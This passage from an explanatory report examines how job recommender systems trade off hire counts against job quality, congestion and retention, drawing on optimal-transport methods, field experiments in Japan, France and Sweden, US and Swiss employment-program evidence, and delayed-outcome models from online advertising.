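value of a hire = (monthly surplus + *q*ⱼ × *G*) / (*r* + *q*ⱼ)

People leave A quickly, so *G* matters a lot for A. If about 37 percent of the people who leave A moved directly into a job as good as B, and the rest went back to searching, A would be worth as much as B. The case against quick, short-lived placements therefore depends on how often they lead to better jobs.

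### What workers value besides pay

A platform that judged jobs by pay alone would miss much of what makes them good, as Mas and Pallais (2017) show in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*. They advertised real telephone interviewing jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas. On the application form, they asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between a standard office job, Monday to Friday from nine to five, and a randomly chosen alternative. They also randomized the difference in pay between the two, which let them estimate how much pay people would give up for each arrangement.

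On average, applicants would accept 20 percent less pay to avoid a job in which the employer set their schedule at short notice. Almost 40 percent would refuse such a job even for 25 percent more pay. They disliked working evenings and weekends more than the unpredictability. They would give up 8 percent of their pay for the option of working from home, but most would not give up any pay to choose their own hours.

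These differences have a large effect on surplus. Suppose searching is worth 1,500 a month to someone, and two jobs each pay 2,000. If the employer sets the schedule in one of them, and this person dislikes that as much as the average applicant did, that job is worth only 1,600 to them. Its surplus is 100, compared with 500 for the other job, so a 20% drop in the job's value removes 80% of its surplus.

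Wages don't appear to make up for such drawbacks. In US survey data, people with irregular schedules earned less than otherwise similar workers, while those who could work from home earned more. A recommender that used only pay data could not detect that a badly paid job was also unpleasant in other ways.

Average preferences can also hide differences between job seekers. Women, especially those with young children, valued working from home and avoiding irregular schedules more than men did. A few applicants would have paid a lot for flexible hours that most people didn't value at all. A platform that used the average weights for every user would serve these people badly, so it would do better to learn what each user cares about.

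Asking people to choose between jobs may be a practical way to measure their preferences. Mas and Pallais gave such choices to real job applicants and similar ones to a nationally representative survey panel with no job at stake, and the two groups' answers were close. But about a quarter of the applicants weren't paying attention to the job descriptions, and the researchers had to correct for this. Without a similar correction, a platform would count some careless clicks as preferences.

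## The case for the job market as a whole

The welfare score ranks vacancies for each job seeker separately, so a recommender that uses it may show hundreds of people the same attractive vacancy. If that vacancy has only one opening, the employer will turn nearly all of them down. Supporters of a market-wide approach want the platform to choose everyone's lists together and judge them by their total effect.

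Suppose the platform shows each of three job seekers, Lena, Marco and Nora, one vacancy, and each applies for the one they see. Vacancies H, J and K have one opening each, and all three people could do any of the jobs equally well.

| Surplus per month | Vacancy H | Vacancy J | Vacancy K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 500 | 450 | 100 |
| Marco | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Nora | 500 | 150 | 100 |

H is the best job for everyone, so separate rankings show it to all three. The employer hires one of them, and J and K stay empty. If the employer picks at random, each person can expect a third of 500, or about 167. A platform that chose the lists together would show J to Lena, K to Marco and H to Nora. All three would get jobs, and the total surplus would rise from 500 to 1,250. Marco gains the least, but his 300 is still well above 167.

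The crowding at H is an example of congestion. Real job seekers see longer lists and can apply elsewhere after a rejection, so some of the harm is lost time rather than lost jobs.

Ranking by welfare gives some protection against crowding, because a vacancy scores lower when applications to it seldom succeed. But the platform estimates the chance of success from past applications, and its own recommendations change that chance. Suppose a vacancy normally attracts 20 equally good applicants, so each has a 5 percent chance of getting the job. If the platform recommends it to 10,000 more people and half a percent of them apply, the extra 50 applicants bring the total to 70, and each applicant's chance falls to 1.4 percent.

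### Ways to spread applicants

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to buyers at the lowest total cost. In a job recommender, the goods are places on people's lists. Each job seeker has a fixed number of places to fill, and each vacancy can take a fixed share of them. The cost of a placement is lower when the vacancy suits the person better. In the example, with one place per person and one per vacancy, the lowest-cost plan gives all three people jobs.

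The Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method for large optimal transport problems, starts from a table of scores with a row for each job seeker and a column for each vacancy. It rescales the rows so that each job seeker has a full list of recommendations, then the columns so that each vacancy gets its share of them, and repeats until both conditions hold. ReCon, which Mashayekhi and colleagues introduced in 2023, used optimal transport to train a job recommender to predict applications and limit crowding at the same time.

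Nathan, Bied and colleagues, in *JoLA*, a 2025 paper, also try to help "orphan" vacancies, which get few or no applications. Employers who hear from nobody may stop advertising, which leaves even fewer vacancies for people to compete over. JoLA trains the recommender to minimize

loss = prediction error + α × average of (*c* − *v*)²

where *v* is the number of lists a vacancy appears on and *c* is the minimum it should appear on. The average covers only vacancies below the minimum, and α sets how much accuracy the platform will give up to help them. In the smaller of the two datasets, 3,876 job seekers with ten places each share 4,337 vacancies, so *c* can't exceed 8. There aren't enough places to show every vacancy to nine people.

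A small change in a vacancy's score usually leaves it on the same lists, so the training process can't use the count *v* to determine which way to adjust the score. JoLA replaces the count with a smooth estimate, based on how far the vacancy's score exceeds that of the last vacancy on each list. The estimate still doesn't help vacancies that appear on no list, so one version also penalizes vacancies that appear on more than *c* lists, which pushes them down and makes room for the others.

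The table shows results for the larger dataset, which contains applications by 42,346 people to 40,542 vacancies on CareerBuilder. Evenness measures how equally the lists cover the vacancies, where 1 means perfectly equally.

| Training method | People with a job they applied for in their top ten | Vacancies on at least eight lists | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 60% | 31% | 0.90 |
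| ReCon | 60% | 49% | 0.97 |
| JoLA, penalty for uneven coverage | 55% | 64% | 0.98 |
| JoLA, penalty for orphans | 56% | 51% | 0.95 |
| JoLA, penalties for orphans and overexposure | 57% | 57% | 0.97 |

ReCon helped many orphans with almost no loss of accuracy. JoLA helped more of them but lost several points of accuracy. The penalty for uneven coverage helped orphans more than the penalty designed for them. This test probably overstates how much spreading recommendations reduces accuracy, because it counts a recommendation as good only if the person applied for that job, and people can't apply for vacancies they never saw. It also can't show whether any method leads to more hires.

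Equal coverage isn't worth much in itself, because an orphan vacancy may be a bad job or need skills that nobody nearby has. Another approach is to maximize the total number of matches or hires the lists can be expected to produce. Su, Bayoumi and Joachims did early work of this kind in 2022, which Bied and colleagues describe as maximizing social welfare. A simple version of the sum, for vacancies with one opening each, is

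expected hires = sum over all vacancies of [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ]

where *n* is the number of applicants and *a* is the chance that the employer finds any one of them suitable. If *a* is 30 percent, the first applicant adds 0.30 hires, the second 0.21 and the third about 0.15. Three applicants for one vacancy produce 0.66 hires on average, while one applicant for each of three vacancies produces 0.90. But if *a* is only 10 percent at one of the three, it is better to send a second applicant to one of the others. (MRet applies the same idea to keeping users on the platform.)

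A platform could also add up the value of each hire, including how long the job is likely to last, instead of counting hires. None of the field experiments below did so.

### Spot work in Japan

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) tested a market-wide rule on Timee, Japan's largest platform for spot work (single shifts of up to a day). The first worker to apply for a shift gets it, without an interview. Employers post shifts from a saved job description, or template, and workers who have marked a template as a favorite are notified of each new shift posted from it. Timee used to show each worker the 16 templates they were most likely to mark as favorites, but many of these popular templates offered few shifts.

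The new rule scores each template. Every place a template posts adds 50 points to its score if a worker fills the place and 175 if nobody does, and the score falls as the template appears on more workers' lists. Templates with higher scores stay eligible for more of the slots on those lists. Among the eligible templates, the system still picks the one each worker is most likely to mark.

In a simulation based on Timee's records from Hokkaido, the share of searching workers who found a shift in each round rose from 57.6 percent under the old rule to 70.0 percent under the new one. The share reached only 64.2 percent when every template was limited to 25 lists. The new rule concentrated recommendations even more than the old one, but on active templates, which had work available. Active templates appeared on about 36 lists per round and inactive ones on about 3, compared with about 19 for both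 under the old rule.

In the field experiment, the researchers randomly chose one of two neighboring prefectures, Aomori, to get the new rule from January 12 to February 11, 2026, while the other, Iwate, kept the old one. Aomori gained about 9 matches a day compared with Iwate (95 percent confidence interval, about 0.5 to 18). The share of posted places that workers filled was already about 84 to 85 percent and didn't change.

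These two results are hard to reconcile. If workers filled the same share of places, the extra matches probably came from employers posting more shifts, or replaced matches that workers would have found by searching. Sekiya and colleagues expect the share to rise later, as workers' lists of favorites change. But the data cover only two prefectures, so a new warehouse in Aomori could produce the same pattern as a better recommender.

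No shift lasts longer than a day, so the experiment provides no evidence about job retention. On a site for permanent jobs, the scoring rule could make retention worse, because employers with high turnover post more vacancies and would therefore get more recommendations.

### Directing job seekers to French firms

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French public website that lists firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised. The researchers chose recommendations to maximize expected hires in each local area. Their model favored firms with high predicted hiring and jobs close to the job seeker's occupation, and assumed that each extra applicant to a firm would add less to expected hires than the one before.

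In November and December 2019, the researchers emailed 533,557 job seekers links to up to eight firms each, and kept another 266,740 as a control group. They followed both groups for four months, until the first Covid lockdown.

| Hired within four months | Control group | Change with emails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contract | 19% | +0.08 points | 0.42 |
| Long-term contract | 4% | −0.07 points | 0.16 |
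| Short-term contract | 15% | +0.14 points | 0.09 |

The emails had little effect partly because few people acted on them. The researchers estimate that a recommendation raised the chance of applying to a firm from about 6.2 to 7.3 percent. But applications to recommended firms were more likely to lead to a hire. About one in 143 did, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across all the firms on the site.

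To measure congestion, Behaghel and colleagues randomly assigned some firms to about 41 job seekers each and others to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77 percent of the time at the first group of firms and 0.66 percent at the second, a relative fall of 13 percent (p = 0.09). Much of this difference is probably chance, because congestion can't easily explain a fall that large. The researchers estimate that the second group received only about 4 percent more applications, which would lower the success rate by about 4 percent even if those firms hired nobody extra.

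The experiment also can't show whether allowing for congestion improves recommendations, because no group received recommendations that ignored it.

The researchers recorded the type of contract but not how long people stayed. The only sign of a gain was in short-term contracts, which is not encouraging for retention. One possible reason is that some firms predicted to hire a lot also have high turnover.

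### When one person's gain is another's loss

Displacement occurs when helping one job seeker get a job keeps another from getting one. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 200 jobs, and a program helps 500 of them. If 110 people in the program and 90 of the others find work, the program seems to raise employment by 4 percentage points, even though 200 people would have found work without it.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment to detect this. They tested job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labor markets. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each market to assign to the program: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They could then compare unassisted job seekers in markets where many others got help with job seekers in markets where nobody did.

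Crépon and colleagues found that after eight months, people assigned to the program were more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of eligible people who weren't in the program, especially in weak labor markets. Overall, the program had very little net benefit. Stable jobs are a closer measure of retention than a count of all hires, but a temporary gain doesn't show how long the jobs lasted. The gain may have faded because the people who got help lost their jobs or because the others caught up.

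Although the program wasn't a recommender, its result suggests that spreading applicants out can help by filling vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. Where nearly every vacancy gets filled anyway, a better list of recommendations mostly changes who gets the job.

A large Swedish experiment with a recommender found much less displacement. For *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built a system for Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board, that recommended vacancies people with similar click histories had viewed. To limit congestion, they left out any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous 30 days. From April 2021 to March 2022, they randomized both sides of the market. Half of 1.9 million users could see recommendations, and half of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them.

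Among about 245,000 users registered with the employment service, 60.5 percent of those without recommendations worked at some point during the follow-up period. Recommendations raised this by 0.4 percentage points, or about 0.7 percent. People applied more often for recommended jobs and less often for others, so total applications hardly changed. In the 2023 draft, recommending a vacancy to someone made them 10 percent more likely to work for that employer. An undated abstract of the same study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, gives a figure of 5 percent.

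Users who saw no recommendations were 1.5 percent less likely to get a job that the site recommended to others than one it withheld from its recommendations. This is a small sign of displacement, though part of the gap may reflect reduced competition for the withheld jobs. The researchers calculate that congestion reduced a 2 percent gain in employment at the vacancies the system selected by less than 0.1 percentage points. However, that calculation compares users who saw recommendations with users who didn't. Both groups faced the extra competition, so most of its effect cancels out in the comparison.

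Le Barbanchon and colleagues also kept recommendations out of some local markets and found no significant displacement when they compared these with the rest. But firms with more recommended vacancies didn't hire detectably more people. The experiment shows that the people who saw recommendations gained, but it doesn't show that employers filled more jobs in total. Recommended vacancies received only 2 percent more applications, so a small rise in hiring would have been hard to detect.

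In the Swedish data, time worked for the recommended employers rose by about the same percentage as the number of hires, so more people got those jobs, but there was no sign that each job lasted longer. The share of months in which users earned anything, from any employer, rose by less than 1 percent. The records end in June 2022, so they cover at most 14 months after a user first received recommendations.

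### A worse list for someone else's benefit

Critics object that people come to a job site for the best job they can get, not to improve the job market. In the example, the platform shows Lena a slightly worse job so that Nora can have H.

Supporters reply that crowded lists already harm Lena. If everyone sees H and she has the same chance as the others, she can expect only 167, much less than the 450 she would get from J. But if the employer at H would always choose Lena, crowded lists give her 500, and the market-wide plan gives her 50 a month less so that Marco and Nora can benefit.

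The platform could require that nobody be worse off than with crowded lists. It would then show H to Lena, K to Marco and J to Nora. All three would still get jobs, and the total surplus would be 950, less than 1,250 but nearly twice the original 500. In practice, the platform would have to predict whom each employer would choose, which is hard when it sees so few hires.

The experiments provide some evidence that market-wide lists don't have to seem worse to users. On Timee, workers were slightly more likely to mark a recommended template as a favorite under the new rule, even though the old one was designed to maximize that likelihood. This is probably because the new lists repeated the same templates less often.

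In Sweden, the gains in employment came mainly from the least popular vacancies. People hired through recommendations didn't earn detectably different wages, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 5 percent. Recommending less popular vacancies may therefore help the job seeker as well as everyone else. Researchers would have to compare these recommendations with lists that include the most popular vacancies to find out whether anyone gives up a better job.

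## Do quick placements lead to better work later?

The case for maximizing hires depends on a job found quickly being a good start, even if the job is poor. The worker earns money sooner, gains experience, meets employers and may move on to a better job. If so, vacancy A in the earlier example, which fills quickly and loses most of its workers within a year, has benefits beyond its own surplus.

Recommender experiments have hardly tested whether quick placements lead to better work later. The French field tests recorded nothing after the hire, and the Swedish one followed users for at most 14 months. Public employment programs have tested it for decades, because they have to decide whether to push people into the first available job. Some have tracked participants' earnings for years afterwards.

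### Paying training centers for quick results

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 created what was for years the largest US federal training program. More than 600 local centers offered low-income people classroom training, subsidized training at firms and help with job search. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, describe how states rewarded centers for results that could be measured quickly, mainly the share of participants in work when they left the program or 13 weeks later, and the wages of those who had jobs. A successful center could raise its budget by as much as 20 to 30 percent.

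The states' reasons would be familiar to a job platform. Early results reach managers in time to act on them, and they cost little to collect. Finding out what the program itself changed takes years and a comparison group, because

effect of the program = earnings with the program − earnings without it

and a placement rate measures only what happens with the program. Suppose 80 of 100 experienced clerks are in work 13 weeks after the program, and 78 would have been anyway. Of 100 people returning to work after years at home, 50 are in work, and 30 would have been anyway. A center rewarded for placements will prefer the clerks, although the program helped only two of them and helped 20 of the others. The measure can also mislead about timing, since someone who goes on to further training counts as a failure in week 13 and may earn more later.

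The researchers used an experiment to compare early results with later effects. Sixteen training centers randomly admitted some of the applicants they had accepted and kept the rest out for 18 months. Surveys recorded both groups' earnings and employment after about 18 months and, for a smaller sample, after 30. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the program, so Heckman and his co-authors sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by age, schooling, welfare receipt, training center and other characteristics. They then estimated the program's effect on each group and checked whether those with better early results had gained more from it.

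Groups with better early results mostly did not gain more later. The results compare four early measures with four later effects, separately for women and men, for a total of 32 comparisons. In 25 of them, the early measure explained less than 5 percent of the variation in effects, and it never explained more than 13 percent. In 20 comparisons, including 15 of the 16 for women, groups with better early results gained less. Only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. The early measures were therefore close to useless for predicting later effects, but there is little evidence that better early results predicted smaller gains. The early measures did best among men, where a group with employment 10 percentage points higher at 13 weeks gained about $1,900 more over 30 months (p = 0.06).

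Measuring employment at 13 weeks instead of on the last day usually made the relationship weaker. This suggests that a 90-day target may not fix the problem, although JTPA counted people as employed whether or not they had kept the same job.

These percentages make the early measures look somewhat worse than they are, because the estimated effects are noisy and no measure can predict noise. For example, women receiving cash welfare gained an estimated $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $900, and each figure has a standard error of about $1,500. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.04). At 18 months, the two groups' estimated gains had been almost the same.

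The experiment also can't show whether the rewards made staff work harder for everyone, which would be a point in their favor. Nor would it necessarily reveal the harm they did. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, give an example with two groups of clients:

| | Classroom training: effect | Classroom training: early result | Job-search help: effect | Job-search help: early result |
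|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

A center that aimed only to maximize effects would train group 1 and give group 2 job-search help, for a total effect of 140. If it is rewarded for early results instead, it gives everyone job-search help, and the total falls to 80. Both groups then have the same early results and the same effects in its records, so the center can't tell from them that group 1 should have been trained. Similarly, a platform that has always ranked vacancies by predicted hires has few records of what people do when shown something else.

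Four of the six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached much the same conclusion. One of them, by Burghardt and Schochet (2001), examined the Job Corps, a federal training program for young people. Centers that ranked in the top third nationally for three years running did not have systematically larger effects over the next four years than those in the bottom third.

The most favorable of the six studies, Zornitsky and colleagues (1988), covered a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Early employment and earnings were associated with larger earnings gains over 32 months. Everyone in the program received the same training for the same occupation, so differences in early results had less to do with differences in service. A job board that recommends everything from harvest work to accounting is more like JTPA.

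*Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* notes that JTPA's rewards motivated agencies to meet the short-run standards, and warns that staff learn over time how to exploit a measure's weaknesses. A recommender trained on the same measure could find those weaknesses faster.

### Two kinds of quick job in Detroit

The JTPA results show that placement rates are a poor guide to who benefits from a program, but not whether taking a quick job helps the person who takes it. The best evidence on that comes from Detroit's Work First program, which required welfare recipients to look for work and gave them little besides help finding it. *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?* (Autor and Houseman, 2010) compared two kinds of job that participants found. About one in five was with a temporary-help agency, which sends workers to other firms for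 short periods. The rest were direct-hire jobs, in which the firm employs the worker itself.

Nonprofit and public contractors ran the program. Where a district had more than one, the city sent new applicants to each in turn, so the date someone applied for welfare determined which contractor they got. This worked like a lottery, so contractors in the same district had similar clients, but some placed more of them in direct-hire jobs and others more with agencies. The contractors disagreed about whether agency jobs helped people in the long run, and they couldn't find out because they couldn't see the state's wage records.

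Suppose one contractor places 5 more clients out of every 100 in direct-hire jobs than its neighbor does, and the two are otherwise alike. If its clients later earn $25 more per quarter on average, each extra placement must be worth

$25 / 0.05 = $500 per quarter

Autor and Houseman made this calculation for both kinds of job at once, using 37,161 program spells that began between late 1999 and early 2003. They measured earnings from the second to the eighth quarter after people entered the program.

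| Effect of a placement, per quarter | Direct-hire job | Agency job |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, simple comparison with people who got no job | +$514 | +$407 |
| Earnings, using contractor assignment | +$493 | −$235 |
| Quarters 2–4 only | +$577 | −$246 |
| Quarters 5–8 only | +$430 | −$228 |
| Chance of being in work, using contractor assignment | +15 points | −3 points |

The simple comparison, which adjusts for age, work history and similar characteristics, makes agency jobs look nearly as good as direct-hire ones. The comparison based on contractors finds no benefit from agency placements and rules out a gain of more than about $5 a quarter. Its estimate of a $235 loss is less certain. Direct-hire placements raised earnings by about half.

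Most of the direct-hire gain, $398 of the $493, came from the job that the worker held longest during the follow-up period. People placed with agencies were more likely to have several employers in the same quarter and earned less from their longest job. At first, agency placements led mainly to more agency work, which added less in earnings than it displaced from direct-hire jobs.

Speed doesn't explain the difference between agency and direct-hire jobs, since three quarters of all the people Work First placed had a job within six weeks, whichever kind it was. Across both kinds, a placement raised earnings by $248 a quarter, so defenders of quick hiring can fairly cite Detroit too. But a system that counts placements treats an agency job the same as a direct-hire one.

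This counts against vacancy A, which could do as well as B only if many people who left it moved straight into jobs as good as B. Agency jobs in Detroit were supposed to lead to better jobs in this way, but they didn't for people whose placements depended on which contractor they had.

Many participants found work through friends or former employers and would have taken the same job whichever contractor they had, so the contractor comparison doesn't measure how agency work affected them. They may have benefited from it, and that could be one reason Autor and Houseman's results differ from nearly all the earlier American and European studies they cite, which found that temporary jobs helped. Another is that those studies may not have fully separated the effect of the job from the skills and motivation of the people who took it.

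The method would also fail if the contractors that placed more people in direct-hire jobs also helped people in other ways, such as through better coaching. Autor and Houseman found no sign that contractors affected later earnings except through their placement rates. Childcare and transport help came from outside the program and was equally available to everyone.

Even the direct-hire gains began to shrink after the fifth quarter. The data stop at two years, so they can't show whether any of the gains lasted longer.

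### Quick jobs compared with training

California's GAIN program for welfare recipients allows a longer comparison. Some counties pushed people to take a job quickly, while others put more emphasis on education and training first. In *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, Hotz, Imbens and Klerman found that the quick-job approach did better in the early years but that its advantage later disappeared. In the version they published in 2006, they concluded that training did better in the longer run.

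A county that judged the two approaches after a year would have chosen quick jobs, and by the later evidence it would have been wrong about which one lasted. The evidence is weaker than an ordinary experiment, however. Counties decided at random who entered the program, but not which approach each person received. To compare approaches, Hotz and colleagues had to adjust statistically for differences between places and their populations. (Other researchers have used the GAIN data to test a method for predicting late effects from early ones.)

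A wider review finds a similar pattern. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015; revised version published in 2018) collected 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job-search help, wage subsidies and public jobs.

| Time since the program ended | Average effect on employment | Median effect | Estimates that were significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a year | 1.6 points | 1.0 points | 40% |
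| One to two years | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | 52% |
| More than two years | 8.7 points | 4.9 points | 61% |

(The last column uses all the studies, while the other two use those that report effects on employment rates in a comparable form.)

This pattern doesn't necessarily show how a typical program's effects change over time, because studies follow people for different lengths of time, and the ones with long follow-ups may have looked at better programs. When Card and colleagues tracked the same program and group over time, effects grew between the first and second periods but not, on average, between the second and third. Most of the growth came from training programs. People in training often stop looking for work while it lasts, so they start behind and catch up later. Programs that helped or pressed people to find jobs quickly had roughly constant effects.

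A constant effect means that, on average, getting a job early didn't leave people with worse prospects two years later. Job-search help also seemed to work relatively well for disadvantaged people.

Card and colleagues' review cites evidence that a year of experience raises lower-skilled workers' pay by no more than 2 or 3 percent, so starting work sooner probably doesn't lead to much higher pay later. In the earlier example, a worker could start at 2,000 a month now or at 2,200 in three months. On that evidence, the three-month head start would add at most 15 a month to the worker's pay, which moves the break-even point for waiting from 33 months to about 35. The worker would still earn slightly more by waiting if the better job lasts three years, but not if it lasts two.

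People can delay work only if they can afford to. Child Trends' *Effectivness of Welfare to Work* (2011) reports that few people in mandatory programs stay in education or training long enough to gain much from it. Many leave welfare first, and parents supporting a family can't put off earning for a benefit that may never come. People who completed a high-school equivalency certificate and then some vocational training did seem to earn more, although that finding does not come from an experiment.

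The most recent long follow-up is the Swiss refugee trial of 2026, which tested placement by algorithm. The gain in employment appeared only after the first year, so anyone who had judged the algorithm by early jobs would have dropped it.

### What carries over to a job platform

The evidence from GAIN and from most of the programs in Card and colleagues' review compares finding work with doing something else, such as taking a course. A recommender usually decides only which vacancies to show someone who is already looking, so the closest parallel is the Detroit program, which steered people toward one kind of job or another.

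The people in Detroit's Work First program were very different from most users of LinkedIn or Indeed. Participants who got no job through the program went on to earn about $920 a quarter on average, and only about 40 percent of them were employed in any given quarter. A stable job makes a large difference to someone in their position. A software engineer with savings and three interviews lined up can turn down a bad offer, and may use a six-month contract to try out an employer. The Detroit estimates are most relevant to public employment services and to sites that list mainly low-paid work.

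Work First also had much more influence over what people did than a recommendation does. Its contractors referred participants to employers and held recruitment events on site, and people who didn't find work faced possible sanctions, whereas the French emails about likely employers only slightly raised the chance of an application. A figure like $493 per placement therefore has to be multiplied by the small share of users who take a different job because of the ranking.

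This makes the effect on the average user small but doesn't change its direction. If a recommender steers enough people from lasting jobs into short ones, the few who are affected can each lose as much as people did in Detroit, even though the loss is hard to see in the averages.

The lesson from JTPA depends less on who the users are. A platform's statistics count hires that would have happened anyway the same as hires it caused. People with good qualifications and recent experience get hired easily, so a platform can raise its hire count by attracting more of them without helping anyone. An experiment that compares two rankings fixes this problem for the hire count, but it doesn't measure what those hires are worth a year or two later.

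### An experiment that would settle it

A platform could answer the question by randomly assigning job seekers to one of two rankings of the same vacancies. One would sort vacancies by the predicted chance of a hire, and the other by that chance multiplied by the job's expected value to the worker, including how long it is likely to last. To detect displacement, the platform should also vary across local markets the share of users who get the second ranking, as the French study did with job placement assistance.

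The main outcome should be total earnings from all employers over three years, taken from payroll or tax records. Two years would be too short, because the gains in Detroit were still changing when the data ended and the difference in the Swiss trial took more than a year to appear. With a year to enroll people, results would take four years. A survey of a random sample could cover schedules, commuting and other things not reflected in earnings.

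Such an experiment would have to be large. In Detroit, the difference between a direct-hire and an agency placement was $728 a quarter. Suppose the second ranking moves 2 users in every 100 from one kind of job to the other, which would raise average earnings by about $15 a quarter. For an average rather than a share, the earlier rule of thumb for the size of each group becomes

16 × (standard deviation of earnings / difference to detect)²

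If average quarterly earnings have a standard deviation of $2,000, each group needs about 300,000 people. If the ranking changes the kind of job that 5% of users get, about 48,000 per group are enough. The Swedish recommender experiment had employment records for about 245,000 users in total, which would have been enough for the second case but not the first.

The same data could show how each kind of job affects later earnings. Like Detroit's contractors, the two rankings would send similar people to different kinds of work, but the platform would need a third ranking to separate the effect of short jobs from that of lasting ones. The estimates would also be valid only if the rankings affected earnings solely through the jobs people take. That might not hold if one list discouraged people so much that they stopped searching, so the platform would need to track searches as well.

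## Can a recommender learn from outcomes that arrive months later?

A study that follows earnings for three years can show which ranking serves people better, but a recommender has to rank vacancies today. Advertisers and streaming services face the same problem with shorter delays. People may buy something weeks after clicking on an ad, or take two months to show whether they like a podcast. These companies have found ways to learn before the results are complete, and some of their methods would work for jobs.

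### Three faults in late outcomes

Suppose a platform looks up what became of last month's recommendations. If it has no record of a hire, the employer may have turned the applicant down, may still be interviewing, or may have hired the applicant without anyone telling the platform. If someone started work three weeks ago and is still there, they may leave next week or stay for ten years.

Waiting makes it possible to record how the interviews ended and how long the worker stayed, but unreported hires will still be missing. The French data have this gap because caseworkers at France Travail may not hear about people who found work outside the service. Bied and colleagues used a national register to fill such gaps, but it helped only when they could link an entry to a particular vacancy posted with the service.

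Most private platforms have less data on outcomes. Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, point out that some have only clicks on profiles. Their data, from the German site XING, contain about 340,000 interactions with vacancies but only about 2,500 with candidates. To train a recommender for recruiters, they used job seekers' behavior in place of recruiters', although the two overlapped by only 55 percent. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) could match only 21 to 25 percent of LinkedIn postings to a hire, depending on the measure. Presumably some of the other vacancies stayed empty, and others went to people whose profiles don't show the new job.

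Unreported hires do the most damage when some employers report more than others, because

observed hire rate = true hire rate × share of hires reported

If one employer hires 4 percent of applicants and 90 percent of those hires are reported to the platform, its observed hire rate is 3.6 percent. Another employer hires 6 percent, but only half of those hires are reported, so its observed rate is 3 percent and it ranks lower. The platform could estimate the share of hires that are reported by asking a random sample of applicants whether they were hired.

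A recommender could also predict the outcomes that haven't arrived yet. *Job Applicant Probability of Confirmed Hire* (Liang, Saxena and Phan, 2019), a patent application from LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, describes a way to do this. A model trained on past hiring decisions scores each applicant's quality. The system gives higher-scoring applicants more weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into a probability that someone will fill the job.

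That probability is available as soon as people apply, but it is a risky training target. A ranker trained on it would learn the first model's mistakes. It could also raise the total probability by sending more applicants to a vacancy with one opening, which would cause congestion.

### Hires that haven't happened yet

The standard way to handle slow outcomes comes from online advertising. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle proposed a model that separates whether something will happen from how long it takes. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, still build on this separation. Applied to hiring, the model is

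P(hire seen after time *e*) = *p*(*x*) × (1 − exp(−λ(*x*) × *e*))

Here *x* describes the job seeker and the vacancy, *p*(*x*) is the chance that a hire will ever happen, and λ(*x*) is the rate at which hires arrive. The average wait is 1/λ(*x*).

The table applies this to two invented employers, each with 1,000 applications made on the same day.

| | Fast employer | Slow employer |
|---|---|---|
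| Average wait for a hire | 10 days | 60 days |
| Hires seen after 7 days | 20 | 7 |
| Hires seen after 30 days | 38 | 24 |
| Hires seen after 90 days | 40 | 47 |
| Hires eventually | 40 | 60 |

Applications to the slow employer are 50 percent more likely to succeed than applications to the fast one, but its hire count doesn't catch up until about day 66. A recommender that counts every missing hire as a failure after 30 days will estimate that applications to the fast employer are 61 percent more likely to succeed. In the meantime, it will show the slow employer to fewer people, which leaves less data to correct the mistake.

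Chapelle's model avoids this by treating a missing hire as undecided. After time *e*, the chance of having seen no hire is

1 − *p*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × exp(−λ(*x*) × *e*)

The first two terms cover applications that will never succeed, and the last covers hires still to come. Training fits *p* and λ to both the missing hires and the waiting times of observed hires. In the example, an applicant who has heard nothing after 30 days still has a 1 in 27 chance of being hired by the slow employer, compared with about 1 in 480 at the fast one.

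The model has trouble learning this from recent applications alone. An employer that eventually hires 100 of its 1,000 applicants, after an average wait of 111 days, would have made about 6 hires after 7 days and 24 after 30, almost the same numbers as the slow employer. Older records can show the difference, but they are misleading if the employer has since changed how fast it hires.

The formula also assumes that a hire is most likely right after the application and becomes steadily less likely after that. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that early models often made this assumption. It suits online shopping better than hiring, where few employers make an offer on the first day. A job platform would do better to estimate a separate share of hires for each week after the application.

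### Newer methods from advertising

Researchers have improved considerably on the 2014 model. Li and colleagues compared TWICE with ten earlier methods for predicting whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy within 30 days. They assigned a score of zero to a system that checks each click after an hour and counts every missing purchase as a failure, and 100 percent to one given all the outcomes in advance.

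| Share of the possible improvement in log loss | Public data | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model (2014) | 24% | 5% |
| MISS (2024) | 70% | 69% |
| IF-DFM (2026) | 68% | 62% |
| TWICE (2026) | 90% | 90% |

MISS combines predictions made after several different waiting times. IF-DFM estimates how the model would have changed if it had known that a supposed failure would become a success. TWICE trains two models, using the relationship

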